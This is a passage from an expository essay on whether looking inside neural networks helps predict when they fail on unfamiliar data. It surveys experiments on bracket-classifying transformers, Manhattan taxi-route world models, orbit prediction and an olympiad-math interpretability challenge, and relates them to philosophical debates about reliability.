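3. They run the earlier question again with the saved activations in place of its own. If those activations do mean "first", the answer should change from David to Carol.
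4. They repeat this with other earlier questions. The more often the expected name comes out, the more likely it is that "Alice" was right.

They tested two changes of form for each task and scored the methods by AUC. The table shows one change per task, with the AUC on familiar questions first and then on changed ones. For confidence, it gives the best of four versions.

| Task | Change | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
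|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? | $ becomes £ | 0.80 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.91 → 0.86 |
| Which name appears once? | Chinese names | 0.94 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.61 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Which country is a city in? | Example cities all from Suriname | 0.84 → 0.74 | 0.90 → 0.86 | 0.91 → 0.93 |
| Multiple-choice exam | Extra option: "The correct answer is A" | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.79 → 0.81 |
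| Hide knowledge of Harry Potter | Reworded request | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.94 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes, and its average AUC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. On the price task, a developer who compared the methods only on dollar prices would have chosen the ordinary probe, which did little better than guessing on prices in pounds. Part of the gain comes from knowing which activations hold the known step. When the researchers trained the same kind of probe on those activations, its AUC on Chinese names rose from 0.61 to 0.81.

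The advantage over confidence was small where researchers knew little about the mechanism. The exam covers subjects from abstract algebra to international law, and the only known step they share is picking one of the lettered options. On the reworded Harry Potter requests, the advantage was within the margin of error. Some activations in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted mistakes poorly, probably because the model computes them equally well whether its final answer is right or wrong.

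Counterfactual simulation can show that a model followed the usual steps, but not that its answer is correct. A model that has learned the wrong country for a city could retrieve that country in the usual way and pass the check. The comparison also left out an obvious behavioral alternative, rewording the question several times to see whether the answer changes. The results are good evidence that a known mechanism predicts mistakes better than confidence does, but they don't show that it predicts them better than this kind of perturbation test.

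### Two rules that fit the same data

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tried to predict which rule a whole model would follow on new data. They trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets as true or false. Let o(j) be the number of opening brackets among the first j characters, c(j) the number of closing ones, and n the length of the string. Two rules fit all the training data:

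- Equal count: a string is true if o(n) = c(n).
- Nested: a string is true if o(n) = c(n) and o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j, so that no bracket closes before one has opened.

Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, and every model reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the same kind. The researchers then tested the models on strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an improper order, such as `)(()`.

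| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
| Opened so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Closed so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The string has three opening and three closing brackets, so it is true under the equal-count rule. By position 3, two brackets have closed but only one has opened, so the string is false under the nested rule.

On the new strings, 66 models followed equal count every time, and 28 followed the nested rule at least 90% of the time. Another 18 called a string true whenever it began with an opening bracket, a rule the researchers had not built into the task. That rule gets about half of the false training strings wrong, so these models can't have been relying on it on those strings. Li and colleagues suspect that it was left over from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar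 strings. This is another case of underspecification, even though the task is simple.

### An attention pattern that can oppose the rule it predicts

Li and colleagues looked at the models' attention heads to predict the rule without using the new strings. An attention head sets how much information one position in the text takes from each of the others. In some models, a head separated the positions where too many brackets had closed from the rest. In the example, such a head would give position 3 either much more or much less attention than the other five.

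Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those that had such a head on familiar strings followed the nested rule on most new strings. The head was present in 68% of the models that followed the rule. Predicting from the head gave an AUC of 0.85 on held-out models. Predicting from the training settings alone (number of layers, number of heads and weight decay) did better, at 0.95. But when the held-out models had a combination of settings that was missing from the other data, the settings gave an AUC of 0.54, little better than chance, while the head gave 0.73.

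To test whether heads that track misplaced brackets help a model follow the nested rule, Li and colleagues made every head spread its attention evenly. Models with heads that attended to the misplaced brackets got worse at following the rule. But models with "sign-matching" heads, which on these strings attended to all the other brackets, got better. Sign-matching heads were about as good a sign of the nested rule as the other type, yet they were making models worse at following it.

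The difference between prediction and causal role is less sharp than this suggests, though. The researchers found the opposite effects when they sorted heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When they sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, which is all a developer would have before deployment, removing the attention patterns tended to make models of both types worse. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to attending to misplaced brackets on the new ones.

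The experiment also shows that causal tests on familiar data can mislead. Removing the patterns lowered accuracy on familiar data by only 0.6% on average, and the size of this effect correlated only weakly (0.24) with the effect on new strings. A developer who ran the ablation before deployment would probably have concluded that the heads hardly mattered.

In a second task, 79 models learned to turn English statements into questions. An attention pattern again predicted which grammatical rule a model would follow (AUC 0.76), but removing the pattern changed almost nothing. Li and colleagues therefore present the reversal in the bracket task only as proof that such cases exist. Their approach also requires many models whose behavior on the new data is already known, which a hospital with one diagnostic model does not have.

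### Taxi routes in Manhattan

The bracket models had learned a rule that may not have been the intended one. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model that gives good directions has learned a street map. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between 4,580 intersections in Manhattan. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes calculated with randomly altered street lengths, and a third from random walks.

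Nearly every next turn the models predicted was legal, but legality is a weak test. Vafa and colleagues illustrate why with a game in which players drop disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

The models could also produce whole routes, and 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible. The researchers then added detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn that still left a way to reach the destination. The table shows the share of routes that stayed valid.

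| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The drop from 99% to 69% understates how often the model failed when it met a detour. The size of the training data suggests that a typical shortest route has about 40 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about two-thirds of routes would have none, so the model must have failed on most of the routes that did.

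Vafa and colleagues also tested whether the models treated different routes to the same place as equivalent. Two taxis at the same intersection with the same destination have the same valid continuations, whichever streets they took to get there. The random-walk model scored 0.50 out of 1, and the other two scored 0.10 or less. The map the researchers drew from the random-walk model's routes included streets that ran in impossible directions and would have needed flyovers. As a control, they drew a map from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate as the model's, and it looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that all three models were far from recovering the real street map.

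### The map inside the taxi model

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map in the random-walk model's activations. For 99.6% of the intersections, they could tell at least 90% of the time from the activations when the taxi was there. They then edited the activations to represent the taxi at a different intersection, one turn from its destination. For 94% of intersections, the model took the correct turn for the new position in more than half of the trials. So the model was using the map to choose its turns.

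Researchers traced the taxi-navigation model's illegal turns to difficulty tracking the taxi's position. The model stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activation. When the signal for the current intersection weakens, the pattern for another can take over, and the model may choose a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's real position. The signal was weakest after at least 60 turns with at least 20 still to go. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of one of the tests that produced illegal turns.

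The diagnosis led to a partial repair. In Beckmann and colleagues' version of the detour test, strengthening the signal for the correct intersection raised the success rate from 63.1% to 71.9%. About three quarters of the failures remained, so either the repair was incomplete or the model has other problems too.

Vafa and colleagues correctly found that the random-walk model was unreliable, but they were wrong about the cause. Their conclusion is better supported for the other two models. Beckmann and colleagues, using the same method, could reliably identify only 12.7% of the intersections in the shortest-route model and 17.1% in the model trained with altered street lengths.

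Inspection can also mislead. Vafa and colleagues trained a probe that found the current intersection in 91% of cases, even in the shortest-route model. The two measurements used different methods, and one counted moments during rides while the other counted intersections. But someone who saw only the 91% figure could have concluded that the model had a nearly complete map.

A good map was also not enough to make a model reliable. Beckmann and colleagues tested a smaller random-walk model whose map was about as accurate as the larger model's. The smaller model succeeded on 77.5% of the detour tests, compared with 63.1% for the larger one, because it lost track of the taxi about a third as often. The researchers could learn this only by running both models.

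### Planetary orbits without gravity

A model can also predict well without having learned the law behind the data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa et al. studied a transformer that predicted planets' paths very accurately. To test whether it had learned Newton's law of gravity, they trained it further on a small set of examples that gave the force on a planet at each point of its path. A model that already represented the law should have needed few examples to predict forces elsewhere. But the formula that best fit its force predictions made no physical sense.

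*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) compares the two things a model might learn here to the work of two astronomers. Kepler described the shape of the planets' orbits, and Newton explained them by a force. Kepler's description is enough to predict where a planet will be next month if nothing new disturbs it. But if a passing star pulled the planets off course, only Newton's law, of the two, could predict their new paths. The experiment therefore gives no reason to distrust the transformer on orbits like those in its training data, but good reason not to rely on it if a passing star disturbed them.

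This test examined outputs, not circuits, so it is open to the same doubt as the map drawn from taxi routes. The model might contain something close to the law even though the extra training failed to draw on it. *From Kepler to Newton* describes the reason for the failure as unclear.

### A competition to detect fragile reasoning

All these models are small or do a single narrow job. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to try the same idea on models that solve olympiad mathematics problems. Each entry receives a problem, a model that solves it and a type of change, such as rewording, misspellings or an irrelevant fact. It must predict whether the model will still be right on most of the changed versions. For each problem, mathematicians wrote a program that calculates the answer from the problem's numbers, so the organizers can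 produce many versions with known answers.

The organizers give examples of strong models failing such tests. On a triangle problem, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 100% to 60% after rewording. On another problem, misspellings reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 60% to 30%. The organizers picked these examples to show large drops, so the figures don't indicate how common such drops are.

The organisers scheduled the final leaderboard for 1 December 2026 and a workshop for 11 December. With the challenge, they released scores for two simple baselines, tested on one 8-billion-parameter model. A probe of the model's activations was right 58% of the time, and a classifier based on signs of uncertainty in the model's reasoning was right 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. The margins of error were about 8 and 10 points, so the difference between the two may be due to chance. Neither baseline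 uses a known mechanism, and nobody has an account of how these models solve olympiad problems that is as detailed as the one Huang and colleagues relied on.

The competition may itself allow a shortcut. Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* describes a choice between a "robust" model that passed all the checks and a "spurious" one that failed at least one. It also states that the practice data will cover every type of model in the final test. If the labels depend mostly on the model, an entry could score well by recognizing the model, without learning anything about how that model solved the problem.

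Entries are scored against the results of a perturbation test, so an entry can at best match those results. The same is true of the other prediction experiments, in which researchers judged every internal measure by how well it predicted behavior. Such a measure is useful when it takes fewer resources than the behavioral test, or when nobody can run that test yet because the new conditions haven't occurred.

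### Whether reliability requires looking inside

Philosophers disagree about whether people need such measures to rely on a model. The bioethicist Alex London argued in 2019 that medicine often does without them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had good evidence that it was effective. According to Grote and colleagues, the philosopher Maya Krishnan also holds that people can justify using a model without seeing inside it, but she makes exceptions for scientific discovery and public trust. Durán's computational reliabilism likewise allows justified trust in an opaque model.

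The taxi experiment supports this position up to a point. The detour test exposed the fragile models, and correctly picked out the most robust of the three, without anyone looking inside them. Krishnan's exception for discovery also fits the planetary model, since someone who wants next month's positions can simply check its predictions, while someone hoping to learn the law of gravity from it would be misled. (Grote and colleagues reply that even in science, a hypothesis has to prove itself in later research, wherever it came from.)

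Validation is only sufficient if it includes the right test. All 270 bracket models would have passed validation on familiar strings, and a few strings like )(() would have separated most of them. Li and colleagues knew to use such strings because they had designed the two rules. A hospital may not suspect that its model has learned a second rule. Looking inside the model can suggest what to test, as it did with the markers on the Covid X-rays. Li and colleagues mention a 2026 study in which Wes Gurnee and others used a language model's attention patterns to propose a specific way to make it fail, then confirmed that it worked.

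The philosopher Eamon Duede thinks that opacity is a deeper obstacle. As Grote and colleagues summarize his argument, scientists rely on an instrument such as a simulation because they can assess the procedure that produces its output, but they can't do this for an opaque model or assess it as they would a human expert. They may still have a record of the model's past successes, but Duede wants more than this kind of brute induction and concludes that we need a new concept of reliability. Grote and colleagues object that he doesn't say what this concept would be, apart from suggesting that we develop better tools for interpretation.

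Beckmann and colleagues did assess a procedure of the kind Duede has in mind, at least for one model with a narrow task. Their findings would not have justified relying on it, because the model got lost even though its map was correct. Huang and colleagues' method suggests a more modest way to fill Duede's gap. It checks whether a known step took place for a particular answer, and they measured how often answers that pass the check are right. This is more informative than a list of past successes and doesn't require understanding the whole model, but it works only for tasks where somebody has already found the step.

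Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, holds that interpretability is a precondition for any plausible assessment of reliability. Statistics can handle errors whose distribution is known, but a model can also be wrong in ways that its assumptions don't allow for. Estimating those errors requires further assumptions that data alone can't supply, because infinitely many models fit any set of data and disagree about the next case. Scientists therefore need grounds for accepting some assumptions over others, and Scorzato proposes simplicity. Deep networks do badly by this standard because their assumptions are very complex.

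The bracket models are a good example of the first half of this argument. They all fitted the same data, but the rule they followed on new strings depended on the number of layers, the weight decay and the random seed. Simplicity is a less certain guide. The equal-count rule is simpler than the nested rule, which adds a condition to it, so someone who used simplicity to choose a model for checking that brackets in computer code match properly would choose the wrong one. Scorzato could answer that knowing what brackets are for is one of the assumptions to weigh, but then choosing the right model depends on that knowledge and very little on simplicity.

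Scorzato also accepts that people don't need to assess a model's reliability when they can check each result independently, as when a laboratory tests the drugs a model suggests. Huang and colleagues' method is most useful where such checks are impractical.

In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that causal claims in the health sciences need evidence both that the cause makes a difference to the effect and that a mechanism connects them. Beckmann and colleagues had both for their claim about the taxi model's illegal turns. The overlapping patterns provided a mechanism, and when the researchers weakened the position signal and added noise, the model made illegal turns from places where it had been making legal ones. Vafa and colleagues inferred an incoherent map from the outputs alone and, for the random-walk model, got the cause wrong. Mechanistic evidence alone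 can also mislead, since the sign-matching heads looked like a plausible mechanism for the nested rule until the ablation showed that they made the wrong kind of difference.

Russo and Williamson's standard therefore works well for claims about why a model fails, but predicting that it will fail can require less evidence. For bracket models with familiar training settings, the settings alone predicted the rule better than the attention heads did. With unfamiliar settings, the heads predicted it better than the settings did, but a few simple attention statistics not based on the bracket rule did about as well as the heads (AUC 0.75 and 0.73, respectively).
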